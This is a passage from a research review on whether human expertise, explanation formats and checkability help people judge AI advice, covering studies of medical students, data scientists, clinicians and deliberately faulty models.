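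Tests and job titles also measure different things. The bird test measured the skill the task required, but only roughly, because it used just six birds. A job title shows that someone has training and experience, but these may not be relevant to the decision. Khanna and colleagues measured skill more thoroughly, using each student's first answers to all 15 questions. However, even the more skilled students had much less experience than a practising doctor, so the results can't show what years of practice add.

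### Error rates, time pressure and small samples

Some of the disagreement may come from how often the AI was wrong. Assume that right and wrong rationales would each have affected the medical students as much as they did with GPT-4o. If the model had been right only half the time, like the AI in the bird and policing experiments, the average benefit would have fallen from 3.3 points to 0.7. At 40 percent accuracy, the rationales would have done slightly more harm than good.

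The finding about abler students who were unsure of themselves is especially sensitive to how often the model is right. These students would break even with a model that was right about 78 percent of the time, just above GPT-4o's 73 percent. If the model were right 90 percent of the time and the gains and losses from its right and wrong answers stayed the same, they would gain 2.0 points on average instead of losing 0.7. They would still lose 12.4 points when the model was wrong, but it would be wrong less often.

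Time pressure could also explain why some experts didn't use what they knew. In another version of the MIT Solve study, Lane and Boussioux (2025) link people's reliance on rationales to the mental effort of screening many ideas quickly. Participants in the policing experiments had three minutes per round. Twelve of the online workers said they followed the AI when its explanation was hard to understand, because working out whether it was right took too much effort. But none of the experiments compared people given more time with people given less, so the effect of time pressure on experts is still a guess.

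Small samples are a more certain problem. Dividing twelve retired officers among four conditions leaves about three in each, so one unusually trusting officer could account for much of the difference in trust. Even 257 medical students were too few to establish whether skill changed the harm from wrong rationales. If the 9-point difference between stronger and weaker students who were unsure is real, an experiment of the same design would need about 900 students to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Recruiting 900 radiologists would be much harder than recruiting 900 students.

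## Does knowing how AI works protect people?

*The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) found that people with and without a background in AI both put unwarranted faith in numbers that nobody had explained to them. This happened even though AI expertise, unlike subject expertise, should help people judge claims about how a model reached its answer.

### Numbers without labels

Participants watched videos of three robots crossing a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch food for trapped space explorers. All three made the same moves. One gave reasons for its moves in ordinary language, another described them without giving reasons, and the third displayed only numbers.

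The numbers were Q-values, a robot's estimates of how good each possible action would be in its current situation. The robot learns these estimates by trial and error and takes the action with the highest value. Suppose the values are 0.9 for moving left, 0.4 for moving forward and −3.0 for moving back. A viewer who knew this could tell that moving back would be a serious mistake, but not whether the danger was a boulder or the lava. The participants knew even less, because the researchers didn't tell them what the numbers were or which moves they belonged to.

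According to *Explainability Pitfalls* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2021), people with an AI background associated numbers with logical, algorithmic thinking. They considered the robot that gave numbers more intelligent even though they found it the hardest to understand, and many expected to be able to use the numbers later. People without an AI background thought the robot must be intelligent because its numbers were so obscure.

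The AI group was more inclined to over-trust the numbers. Its members probably knew that such figures often help engineers and assumed these would too. However, the study measured only people's impressions. All the robots reached the food safely, so nobody had a chance to accept a bad decision.

### What data scientists missed

In a more practical test, reported in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model with faulty data. The model used 1994 US census records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Six participants had a model simple enough to plot as a separate curve for each feature. The other five used SHAP, a popular tool that scores how much each feature raised or lowered a prediction.

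The researchers planted four faults in the data and asked a question about each affected feature. They also asked two questions about common problems in machine learning.

| Problem | What participants saw | Noticed by (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Age changed to 38, the average, for 10% of high earners | 4 |
| Duplicate categories | Federal employees listed under three different names | 1 |
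| Redundant features | Education recorded in two features | 3 |
| Arbitrary categories | Weekly hours grouped as 0–30, 30–60, 60–90 and over 90 | 3 |
| Old data | A question about whether the model would work today | 10 |
| Too few examples | A question about how to improve the model, using 20 of its errors | 8 |

Participants noticed an average of 2.5 of the six problems. Most did well on the last two, which they could recognise from general knowledge of machine learning. But they missed the planted faults 33 times out of 44, even though the researchers gave them credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion.

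The altered ages show how people can miss a fault even when an explanation reveals it. Because so many high earners now appeared to be 38, the model learned to predict higher incomes at that age, and the charts showed a spike there. The spike accurately reflected the model and was a clear sign that something was wrong with the data. One participant wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another ran a statistical test on the data, found that it agreed with SHAP and concluded that nothing was wrong. But the test used the same faulty data, so its agreement with SHAP was not evidence that the data was sound.

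Participants rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Some trusted the tools partly because they were popular and publicly available.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning, using the same data and models. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. These people had less confidence in the model, but they weren't detectably less willing to deploy it. About two-thirds of all participants leaned towards deployment. Only 5.6 percent could accurately say what the scores meant on charts of single predictions, and only 1.9 percent could on charts of the whole model. Many mistook the scores for the model's predictions.

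Participants with more experience read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. They were also slightly less confident in the explanations and the model, but experience accounted for only about 3 and 7 percent of the variation in confidence, respectively (correlations of −0.17 and −0.27). One person with two months of experience worried about the spike in the late thirties, while another with four years saw no warning signs in the rearranged charts.

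In *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021), practitioners did better with a different tool. Most of the ten used it successfully to answer questions, although they struggled with background ideas such as prior probabilities (how common each answer is before anyone considers the evidence). The paper recommends good tutorials even for experienced users, but Kaur's participants had tutorials too, so a tutorial alone may not be enough.

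### Experts who trusted too little

More recent work has found that experts can make the opposite mistake. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) studied 23 data scientists aged 21 to 30, and used a test of AI knowledge and an interview to class 12 as experts and 11 as novices. Participants used SHAP charts to explore a model that predicted who survived the sinking of the Titanic, then answered ten questions about the data and the model.

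Novices got 80.9 percent of the questions right and experts 74.2 percent. This difference, less than one question in ten, could easily be due to chance in groups this small. Both groups rated their confidence at about 6 out of 7.

Novices treated SHAP as the truth about the data and rarely checked it another way. This was risky because they sometimes misread the charts. One remembered a chart showing that men were more likely to survive than women, when the reverse was true.

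The experts skimmed the charts, wrote their own code to test their ideas and often dismissed SHAP's output. Some charts contained signs that the model had learned too much from a few unusual passengers. Several experts blamed SHAP for these signs and took them as another reason to ignore it. Only two recognised that the charts pointed to a possible fault in the data or the model.

### Different formats mislead different people

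*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) measured decisions as well as opinions. Its 283 online participants predicted which Portuguese university students would drop out. Each participant judged 15 students from information such as grades, family background and debts, then saw an AI's answer and made a final decision. The AI was right about 11 of the 15 students. One group saw no explanation, while the others saw which facts had influenced the AI most, shown as a bar chart, as text or as coloured highlights in the student's record.

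When participants were right and the AI wrongly contradicted them, those with AI experience switched to the wrong answer 32.3 percent of the time, compared with 40.2 percent for those without. Text explanations misled people without AI experience most, at 73.3 percent, compared with 36.9 percent for those with it. Bar charts misled people with AI experience most, at 59.0 percent, perhaps because they associated charts with careful analysis, much as the people who watched the robots associated numbers with logic.

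These differences are only descriptive. The only statistically reliable result about AI experience was that it weakened the effect of text on whether people changed their minds, with right and wrong advice combined. Some groups must also have been small. The overall averages imply that people with AI experience made about three-quarters of the decisions. If the proportion was similar in the text group, the 73.3 percent figure probably comes from no more than about 20 people, each of whom saw only four wrong answers from the AI.

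If most people recruited online say they have experience with AI, saying so can't be strong evidence of technical knowledge. Using a chatbot every day may also affect people differently from working with explanation tools. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people charts that explained an AI's decisions, with and without text from a language model. The text raised trust by 0.26 points on a five-point scale. The increase was larger among people who often used AI in everyday life and smaller among those who often used explanation tools.

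This result was exploratory and based on ratings, and the experiment didn't test whether the extra trust was deserved. Frequent users of explanation tools also seem to have given higher ratings in general, which left less room for an increase. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat a regular chatbot user and a data scientist as equally "experienced".

### Familiarity and misleading explanations

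In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) studied how familiarity with AI affects trust in explanations written to mislead. They gave 205 people 40 questions, each with an AI's answer and an explanation. For 30 of the questions, the answer was wrong and the explanation misleading. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7.

| Familiarity with AI | Trust when AI wrong | Trust when AI right | Difference | Number of ratings |
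|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.68 | 4.60 | −0.08 | 38 |
| Slight | 4.31 | 4.97 | 0.66 | 609 |
| Moderate | 4.44 | 4.79 | 0.35 | 3,822 |
| High | 4.46 | 4.81 | 0.35 | 2,883 |
| Expert | 4.17 | 4.59 | 0.42 | 187 |

Fan and colleagues report that experts trusted the misleading explanations less than people with no familiarity with AI did. But these two groups gave only 38 and 187 ratings, equivalent to about one person and five people, since each participant answered 40 questions. Among the three groups in between, which gave 97 percent of the ratings, trust in wrong answers rose slightly with familiarity. People who were slightly familiar with AI showed the largest difference in trust between right and wrong answers. Experts also gave lower trust ratings to right answers, which looks more like general distrust than an ability to spot bad explanations.

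Knowledge of the subject seemed to help more. When participants said they had relied on what they already knew, their average trust was 5.76 for right answers and 4.47 for wrong ones. When they said they had relied on the explanation, the averages were almost equal, at 4.59 and 4.53. The first difference may be exaggerated, because people were probably more likely to say they had used their own knowledge when they recognised a right answer.

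### Better judgment or general distrust?

In the experiment by Spillner and colleagues, people with AI experience rejected more of the AI's wrong answers than people without it, but they also rejected more of its right ones. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to its answer 47.1 percent of the time, compared with 51.0 percent for people without experience. This is what we would expect if AI expertise only makes people more distrustful, rather than helping them detect bad advice.

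D-prime and response bias can separate the two effects. D-prime is higher when people are better at telling right advice from wrong, and response bias is positive when they lean towards rejecting advice. The table gives both for these results, counting only cases in which the person and the AI disagreed at first.

| Group | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | d-prime | Response bias |
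|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experience, all formats | 47.1% | 32.3% | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| No AI experience, all formats | 51.0% | 40.2% | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| AI experience, text | 51.1% | 36.9% | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| No AI experience, text | 76.7% | 73.3% | 0.11 | −0.68 |
| AI experience, bar charts | 53.0% | 59.0% | −0.15 | −0.15 |

Overall, the experienced group was more reluctant to follow advice and slightly better at choosing which advice to follow. If the two groups had differed only in reluctance, with the same ability to tell right advice from wrong (d-prime), the experienced group would have followed about 42.6 percent of the right advice instead of the 47.1 percent they did follow. That 4.5-point difference is the best evidence in the overall figures that they were better at telling right advice from wrong, but it could be due to chance. With text, the experienced group's advantage in d-prime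 was larger, but so was the difference in reluctance. With bar charts, the experienced group followed wrong advice more often than right advice.

The extra caution made little difference to how often people reached the right answer. Experience reduced the harm from wrong advice by 7.9 percentage points and the benefit from right advice by 3.9. The caution would therefore help on average if the AI were right in fewer than 67 percent of disagreements, and hurt if it were right more often than that. The published averages suggest that the AI was right in about 64 percent of them, which would put the experienced group ahead by only about 0.4 points.

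The experienced group also showed little sign of examining the explanations more closely. AI experience had no detectable effect on how long people took over their final decisions. In nearly half of all cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's answer and explanation. The researchers hid an instruction in one explanation to see who was reading, and 87 percent of the people shown that explanation missed the instruction. That was an easy case in which the AI agreed with everyone, so people may have read more carefully when the AI disagreed with them.

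So ordinary experience with AI seems mainly to make people more distrustful, and even that depends on the format. The evidence that people can detect faults is somewhat stronger for those with technical skills. In the survey by Kaur and colleagues, data scientists who read the charts more accurately were less willing to deploy the model, even after the researchers controlled for years of machine learning experience. But every model in the survey had learned from the faulty data, so the survey can't distinguish people who found the faults from people who would have refused to deploy any model. To tell them apart, researchers would also need to show data scientists charts of sound models.

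## Can people check explanations of problems they could not solve themselves?

People don't always use the knowledge they have. Medical students gave up right answers after reading convincing rationales, and data scientists overlooked faults visible in their charts. One reason may be that checking an explanation is often as much work as solving the problem. But some answers are much easier to check than to find. A person who would need ten minutes to find the way out of a large maze can see in seconds whether a path drawn on it runs through a wall. If explanations were as easy to check, people could supervise models that were better at the task than they were.

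### When an explanation settles the question

An explanation is checkable if testing its claims against available evidence takes the reader less effort than solving the problem alone. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps someone decide a single case only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. Highlighted text sometimes does this. If a model answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted source that gives his birthplace, that sentence is enough to verify the answer. But if a model classifies a film review as positive and highlights praise for the special effects, the reader still has to read the rest of the review, because it may be harshly negative.

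Fok and Weld listed 29 comparisons from earlier studies and asked whether people working with an AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. They judged that the explanations allowed verification in five comparisons, and in all five the people and AI together did better than either alone. In the other 24, explanations never clearly produced that result. However, Fok and Weld could already see the studies' results when they classified them, which may have influenced their judgments.

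In their view, whether an explanation is faithful hardly matters for a single decision. A valid path through a maze is useful even if the model found the exit some other way. Even an inaccurate model can help. Suppose it names the object in a photograph correctly only 10 percent of the time, but its explanations always let people tell whether it is right. Someone who would score 80 percent alone can accept the model's right answers and solve the rest herself, for an accuracy of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82 percent. Because she can reject every wrong answer, any model accuracy above zero would raise her score.

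Many explanations allow checking in only one direction. If a proposed path through a maze crosses a wall, the reader knows that the path fails, but not whether the maze has another way out. A small change to the question can also make the same explanation much less useful. If the task is to find the closest of three exits, a path to one of them is little help. Fok and Weld expect that showing the shortest path to each exit would be enough, though the reader would still have to trust that no shorter paths existed.

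### What checking costs

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) treat checking as a choice. A person can solve the problem alone, check the model's answer or accept it unchecked, and she weighs the effort of each option against what a right answer is worth to her. Many earlier experiments found that explanations didn't reduce overreliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues think this was because checking the explanations took about as much effort as doing the task.

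In this example with invented numbers, a model finds the right path through a maze 80 percent of the time. A person who tries to solve a maze always succeeds, and she solves it herself if she checks the model's path and finds a fault. The table gives the value of each option in minutes of effort, after subtracting the average time it takes. The best option in each row is in bold.

| Situation | Solve alone | Check first | Accept |
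|---|---|---|---|
| Hard maze (5 minutes to solve), path drawn on it (half a minute to check), right answer worth 10 minutes | 5 | **8.5** | 8 |
| Same maze, path given as written directions (2 minutes to check) | 5 | 7 | **8** |
| Written directions, right answer worth 20 minutes | 15 | **17** | 16 |
| Easy maze (half a minute to solve), drawn path (half a minute to check), right answer worth 10 minutes | **9.5** | 9.4 | 8 |

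In general, checking is better than accepting when

(1 − p) × (V − s) > c

where p is the model's accuracy, V is the value of a right answer, s is the effort of solving the problem and c is the effort of checking.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested these ideas in five studies with 731 people recruited online. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI picked the right one 80 percent of the time. When it was wrong, the path it gave always went through a wall.

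On the largest mazes, people followed wrong advice less often when they saw the path drawn on the maze than when they saw only the AI's answer. The path made no difference on small mazes, as the researchers had predicted, or on medium mazes, where they had expected it to help.

Written directions such as "left, left, up" led to more overreliance than drawn paths on both medium and large mazes, and worked no better than advice with no explanation. In a small follow-up, the AI's path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version followed wrong advice. People also followed wrong advice less often when each right answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

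In the last study, people could solve a maze with only the AI's answer or accept a lower payment to see an explanation too. They gave up about 17 more credits out of 100 for a drawn path on a medium maze than on an easy one, and about 19 more for a drawn path than for written directions. The sums were tiny, since 100 credits were worth at most 10 cents.

The evidence about mazes is good, because the researchers registered most of their predictions in advance and the main result for large mazes was replicated in a second group of people. But everyone knows a path can't go through a wall, and every wrong answer came with a flaw that anyone could see. A rationale for a wrong diagnosis may contain no such flaw, or one that only a specialist would recognise.

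### Pictures and logic

The experiments by Cohen and colleagues seem to show the same effect outside mazes. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), a blog post about the revised version of their paper, reports that on visual puzzles, one of the two main tasks, people recovered from the model's errors less than half as often with rationales as with probabilities. But the differences among the four kinds of help fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055). The first version of the paper had "The Persuasion Paradox" in its title. In August 2026 the researchers dropped that title and concluded that no single kind of support works for every task.

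On law-school logic questions, people who read the model's rationales were right 72.5 percent of the time. They were the only group to do better than the model, which was right 60 percent of the time. They also recovered from 47.5 percent of its errors, compared with 35.0 percent for people who saw probabilities.

Some rationales are easier to check than others, which could explain the difference. If a rationale claims that an argument confuses correlation with cause, the reader can check the passage. A rationale for a visual puzzle describes shapes in words, so the reader has to turn the words back into shapes before comparing them with the picture. The written directions for the mazes were similar, and they didn't help either.

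But the human experts' rationales for the logic questions were also in words, and people who read them scored 17 points lower. Fok and Weld classed rationales for logic questions, from an earlier experiment they had helped run, as explanations that don't allow verification. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggested that the rationales in that experiment were too complicated to help. If researchers judge whether a rationale is checkable by whether it helped, checkability can't explain why some rationales help and others don't. They would need to measure checkability beforehand, for instance by timing how long people take to solve a problem and how long they take to check an explanation of it.

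Most of the rationales' advantage over probabilities came from cases where the model was right. The reported figures imply that in those cases, people with rationales gave the right answer about 89 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for people with probabilities. They may have checked the reasoning and found it sound, or it may only have persuaded them. Persuasion alone wouldn't explain why they also caught more errors, but with about 20 people in each group, that difference could be due to chance. SmarterArticles notes that the two experiments used different models and styles of explanation as well as different tasks.

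### Judging answers to exam problems

Palod and colleagues tested more directly whether people can judge answers they couldn't have found. They recruited people who had finished high school and gave each eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. Participants were meant to know enough to follow an explanation but rarely enough to solve the problem. For each problem, they saw an answer from the language model DeepSeek R1 and earned 25 cents if they correctly judged whether it was right.

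One problem was to find the integral of x² cos x / (1 + eˣ) from −π/2 to π/2. The trick is to add the function to its mirror image, in which −x replaces x. The factors 1/(1 + eˣ) and 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) always add up to 1, which leaves x² cos x, a function that students learn to integrate. Few people leaving school would think of this, but many could confirm with a calculator that the two factors add up to 1 when x is 1 (0.27 + 0.73). Someone who remembers some calculus could therefore check a good explanation of this answer.

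About 25 people saw each kind of help. One group saw only the answer. Another saw the reasoning trace, which is the text DeepSeek R1 wrote before it answered, including hesitations and second thoughts. A third saw a short summary of the trace, which is closer to what most companies show their users. The fourth read a justification by another model, which the researchers had told to explain why the answer was correct. The fifth read that same model's arguments for and against the answer.

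| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d-prime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 |
| Justification | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 |
| For and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 |

In Palod and colleagues' study, d-prime, which measures how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, was about the same for reasoning traces as for for-and-against explanations. People who read traces were more willing to accept both right and wrong answers. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that only for-and-against explanations improved people's ability to tell the two apart. For-and-against explanations would still be the better choice where accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

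None of these differences is firmly established. In the paper's statistical model, people judged answers significantly more accurately with for-and-against explanations than with the answer alone (p = 0.032), and accepted significantly more wrong answers with one-sided justifications than with for-and-against explanations (p = 0.017). But these were two of a dozen such comparisons, and neither would remain significant after the usual correction for multiple comparisons. In a simpler comparison, the improvement in accuracy was 7.3 percentage points, with a plausible range from a loss of 2.6 to a gain of 17.

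Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they knew the solution, might find it with more time, or couldn't solve the problem. The table shows how often each group judged the answer correctly, with the false trust rate in brackets. Half the answers were right, so guessing would be correct about 50 percent of the time.

| What people saw | Knew the solution | Might solve it | Couldn't solve it |
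|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80.0% (29.2%) | 47.4% (51.0%) | 46.7% (54.3%) |
| Reasoning trace | 63.6% (33.3%) | 61.7% (41.3%) | 58.9% (43.9%) |
| Summary of the trace | 79.2% (21.4%) | 51.8% (44.9%) | 57.0% (48.1%) |
| Justification | 76.9% (33.3%) | 61.0% (37.3%) | 51.2% (53.6%) |
| For and against | 61.5% (28.6%) | 64.0% (35.7%) | 56.7% (45.9%) |

People who knew the solution did best with the answer alone, since they only had to compare it with their own. People who couldn't solve the problem did best with the full reasoning trace, on both measures. They did almost as well on false trust with the for-and-against explanation, but with the justification they did only about as well as guessing. The paper's introduction recommends for-and-against explanations for people who aren't confident of solving a problem, but this holds only for those who thought they might solve it with more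 time.

People who couldn't solve the problem scored 58.9 percent at best, only about nine points better than guessing. They may not have done much checking. The researchers expected the whole study to take 20 minutes, which leaves at most two and a half minutes for each exam problem, including reading a long trace.

Some of the arguments against an answer listed possible mistakes that the solution didn't contain. DeepSeek R1 had solved the integral correctly, but the arguments against its answer included mistaking an even function for an odd one and getting −1 instead of 1. A reader who knows calculus could use such a list to decide which steps to check. Other readers could only take it as a reason to doubt the answer, which was useful in this experiment because half the answers were wrong.

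Participants were poor judges of whether an explanation had helped them. In 83 percent of cases, they said that a one-sided justification helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, although a different model had written the justification afterwards. They said the same of 56.5 percent of the reasoning traces. They accepted 86.7 percent of the answers when they found the trace helpful, compared with 35.6 percent when they didn't, but they judged fewer of those answers correctly (55.8 percent compared with 66.7 percent). A confusing trace may itself be a sign that the model's reasoning went wrong.

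### Finding a planted mistake

People do better when the problems are easier and the mistakes are easy to see. For *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) recruited 50 people through university classes to check solutions to school arithmetic problems, factual questions with source texts, and logic puzzles. OpenAI's GPT-5 had solved each problem in six formats, all with the right answer, and the researchers planted a single error in some of the solutions. Participants had to say whether a solution contained an error and, if so, in which step.

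| Format | Favourite of (of 50 people) | False alarms | Planted errors located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 3 | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain steps | 11 | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Most common result of five attempts | 0 | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| Plan, then steps | 13 | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| A series of smaller questions | 11 | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| General template, then its application | 7 | 17.4% | 52.2% |

A false alarm is a report of an error in a correct solution. Lim and colleagues emphasise that people preferred the more structured formats but checked plain steps best. The difference in preference is only two people, 13 against 11. Each participant looked for errors in just one problem, so the lowest and highest false alarm rates probably come from two and five people.

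The differences in finding errors are larger. People located nearly every error in plain steps but little more than half of those in solutions that began with a plan or a template. A plan may give readers more to compare with the working, and more places where the error could be. But participants saw the same problem in all six formats, some with the planted error and some without, so they could find it by noticing where two solutions conflicted, which someone with a single explanation can't do. The solutions also averaged fewer than four steps, and the participants could probably have solved many of the problems themselves.

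### When every statement is true

A person can confirm every statement in an explanation and still not know whether the answer is right. Suppose a model labels a chest X-ray as pneumonia, and a white patch in the lower left lung is given as the reason. The doctor looks and sees the patch. But bleeding in the lung can also cause a white patch, so seeing it doesn't settle the diagnosis.

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) found that such explanations mislead people. They asked 85 doctors and medical students to judge 80 chest X-rays each. The participants had training in reading chest X-rays but weren't radiologists. An AI suggested one finding per image and was right 70 percent of the time. It gave its suggestion alone, with a heat map, with a rationale, or with both. Three radiologists had rated how much of each explanation was factually correct.

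When the AI was wrong but its rationale was mostly correct, people agreed with the AI about 10 percentage points more often than without an explanation. Rationales were also the most popular kind of help. Participants thought the AI that gave rationales was more accurate than the one that gave heat maps, although all four versions were equally accurate.

Across all the wrong suggestions, people were 7.3 points less accurate with rationales alone than with rationales and heat maps together. The heat map may have helped by showing people where to look for the AI's supposed evidence. The combination raised accuracy by 6.3 points over no explanation when right answers came with mostly correct explanations and wrong answers came with poor ones, but a supervisor can't know in advance whether an answer and its explanation match in this way.

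People also took longer with a rationale, averaging 42.8 seconds per image compared with 36.0 seconds without any explanation. So the rationales gave people more to read, but people still had to interpret the image themselves. Vasconcelos and colleagues would expect people to stop checking in this situation.

### Supervising a model that knows more

Psychologists who study groups call an answer demonstrable if one person can prove it to the others. Fok and Weld explain that a group can solve a demonstrable problem if just one member finds the answer, provided that the others know enough to recognise it. A supervisor is in the same position as those other members when her model is better at the task than she is. Subject expertise matters here because it saves her from having to look things up when she checks the answer.

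Some explanations take very little expertise to check. If a model outputs 83 and 97 as the factors of 8,051, anyone can confirm the answer with one multiplication, even though finding the factors by hand takes much longer. A long argument is harder to check, even if each step is simple. At 30 seconds a step, a thousand steps take more than eight hours.

For mathematics and some software, a computer can do the checking. A model writes its proof in a formal language, and a program called a proof assistant checks every step against the rules of logic. A mathematician can then rely on the proof without following it, as long as the program works properly. She still has to make sure the theorem it checked is the one she wanted. For example, a proof that a hospital's software never crashes doesn't show that it calculates the right dose.

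Most decisions that people make with AI have no such proof. Nobody can prove today that a borrower will repay a loan or that a released prisoner won't reoffend, because the outcome depends partly on things that haven't happened yet. A rationale for such a prediction may include facts that a supervisor can check, such as the borrower's income, but she has to largely trust the step from those facts to the prediction.

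Suppose a model is right 95 percent of the time and a doctor 80 percent, and she can't tell its good rationales from its bad ones. She would do best to accept every answer. The rationales could then improve her accuracy only by persuading her to accept more answers, and persuasive nonsense would do that equally well. Fok and Weld argue that accepting a much better model's advice is reasonable even when it turns out to be wrong. That is fair to the doctor, but if she accepts every answer, she no longer catches the model's errors.

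Better models also make checking less worthwhile, even when it is possible. In the invented example of the hard maze with a drawn path, checking is worthwhile if the model is wrong more than one time in ten. If it is wrong only one time in a hundred, half a minute of checking is worthwhile only when a right answer is worth more than 55 minutes of effort. People who weigh effort against benefit in this way will stop checking reliable models except when the stakes are high, and will miss the few errors in the answers they don't check. A proof assistant avoids this problem because its checks take none of the supervisor's effort.

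## How does the purpose of an explanation change its effect?

An explanation can suit one purpose and fail another even when it is true. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that used a wide range of hospital records to predict which patients in intensive care would die. Inspecting the model showed that it used a visit from a priest as a strong sign of imminent death. A doctor who wants to know how ill a patient is might find this useful, because someone at the bedside evidently thought the patient was dying. A developer should see it as a fault, because the predictions could go wrong if priests began to visit more or fewer patients. A relative who asks why the model expects the patient to die would learn nothing about the patient's illness.

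### Noticing a fault while making a diagnosis

Regulators have hoped that doctors will notice such faults as they work. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in 2022 and early 2023 with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and published the results in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 2023. The clinicians read about patients with respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

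Some of the AI advice came from ordinary models and some from models the researchers had deliberately biased. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that rated pneumonia as highly likely in anyone aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs. About half the clinicians saw heat maps with the advice. The clinicians' accuracy was 73 percent without AI, and the table shows how many percentage points it changed with the advice.

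| Model | Bare advice | With heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Each clinician made nine judgments with biased advice, three for each of three patients, so a loss of 11.3 points is about one extra mistake. The heat maps reduced that loss by about a fifth. Their true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so they may have helped somewhat, but they almost certainly didn't undo all of the harm.

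The Hospitalist reports that the biased advice mainly led clinicians to diagnose diseases that patients didn't have. Jabbour told the publication that the researchers meant the heat maps to look obviously wrong and were surprised that clinicians kept relying on the advice.

The clinicians' purpose may be part of the reason. They had to diagnose patients, and nobody asked them whether the model was sound. A heat map on one X-ray shows that the model responded to bone, but not that it gives every 80-year-old the same rating. Someone looking for a fault in the model would compare older and younger patients. A busy doctor might dismiss the highlighted bones as a software quirk and still take the rating seriously. The study can't confirm this because it had no comparison group asked to judge the models.

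The experiment is several years old, and it tested only heat maps. Heat maps also seem to add little to advice from models without a planted bias. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5 percent without AI, 87.7 percent with an AI's prediction, and 88.5 percent with both the prediction and a heat map. The increase from adding the heat map was not statistically significant.

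### Looking for a fault that nobody has named

Even people whose job is to find faults may not know what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, built models with known faults to see whether explanations would reveal them. For one model, they pasted a hospital's tag onto hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, then trained the model to sort X-rays by age group. To confirm that the model relied on the tag, they added the tag to X-rays it had placed in other age groups and checked that it moved more than 85 percent of them to the pre-puberty group. Other models relied on a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

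When an X-ray had a tag, the faulty model's heat maps highlighted it, but heat maps from sound models often did too, even though those models didn't use the tag. When an X-ray had no tag, the faulty model's heat map showed no clear sign of the fault. An engineer could therefore reject a sound model or approve a faulty one, depending on which images they saw. The blurred background was hard to detect in either case.

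The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to judge models that identified dog breeds. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some had learned beforehand which irrelevant cues a model might use. The table gives the median ratings. "Concept scores" measure how much a model depends on a chosen feature, such as stripes, and "training images" are the examples that most influenced a prediction.

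| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and concept scores leaned towards rejecting the faulty models. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that none of the explanations worked when people didn't already know about the cue, but the ratings are a little more encouraging. Without a warning, people who saw heat maps or concept scores rated faulty models a point lower than sound ones, while people who saw no explanation rated both the same. These explanations seem to have raised doubts without giving people enough reason to reject the models. Training images lowered the ratings of sound and faulty models equally, which looks like general distrust.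 But medians on a five-point scale are crude, and chance probably explains why people with a warning and no explanation preferred the faulty models.

Other researchers questioned the conclusion in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), which proposed a way to compare all types of explanation on this problem and argued that some may be able to reveal a cue that nobody has named.

Concept scores only cover concepts that someone thinks to test, so subject expertise helps. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) describes methods that show experts which features a model uses and let them decide which are irrelevant. In the invented case of the mole classifier, a skin doctor would think of testing for purple ink long before a developer did. High test accuracy wouldn't have alerted either of them to the problem. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations,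 Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) explains that test data often contains the same misleading cues as training data, so a model that relies on them still scores well.

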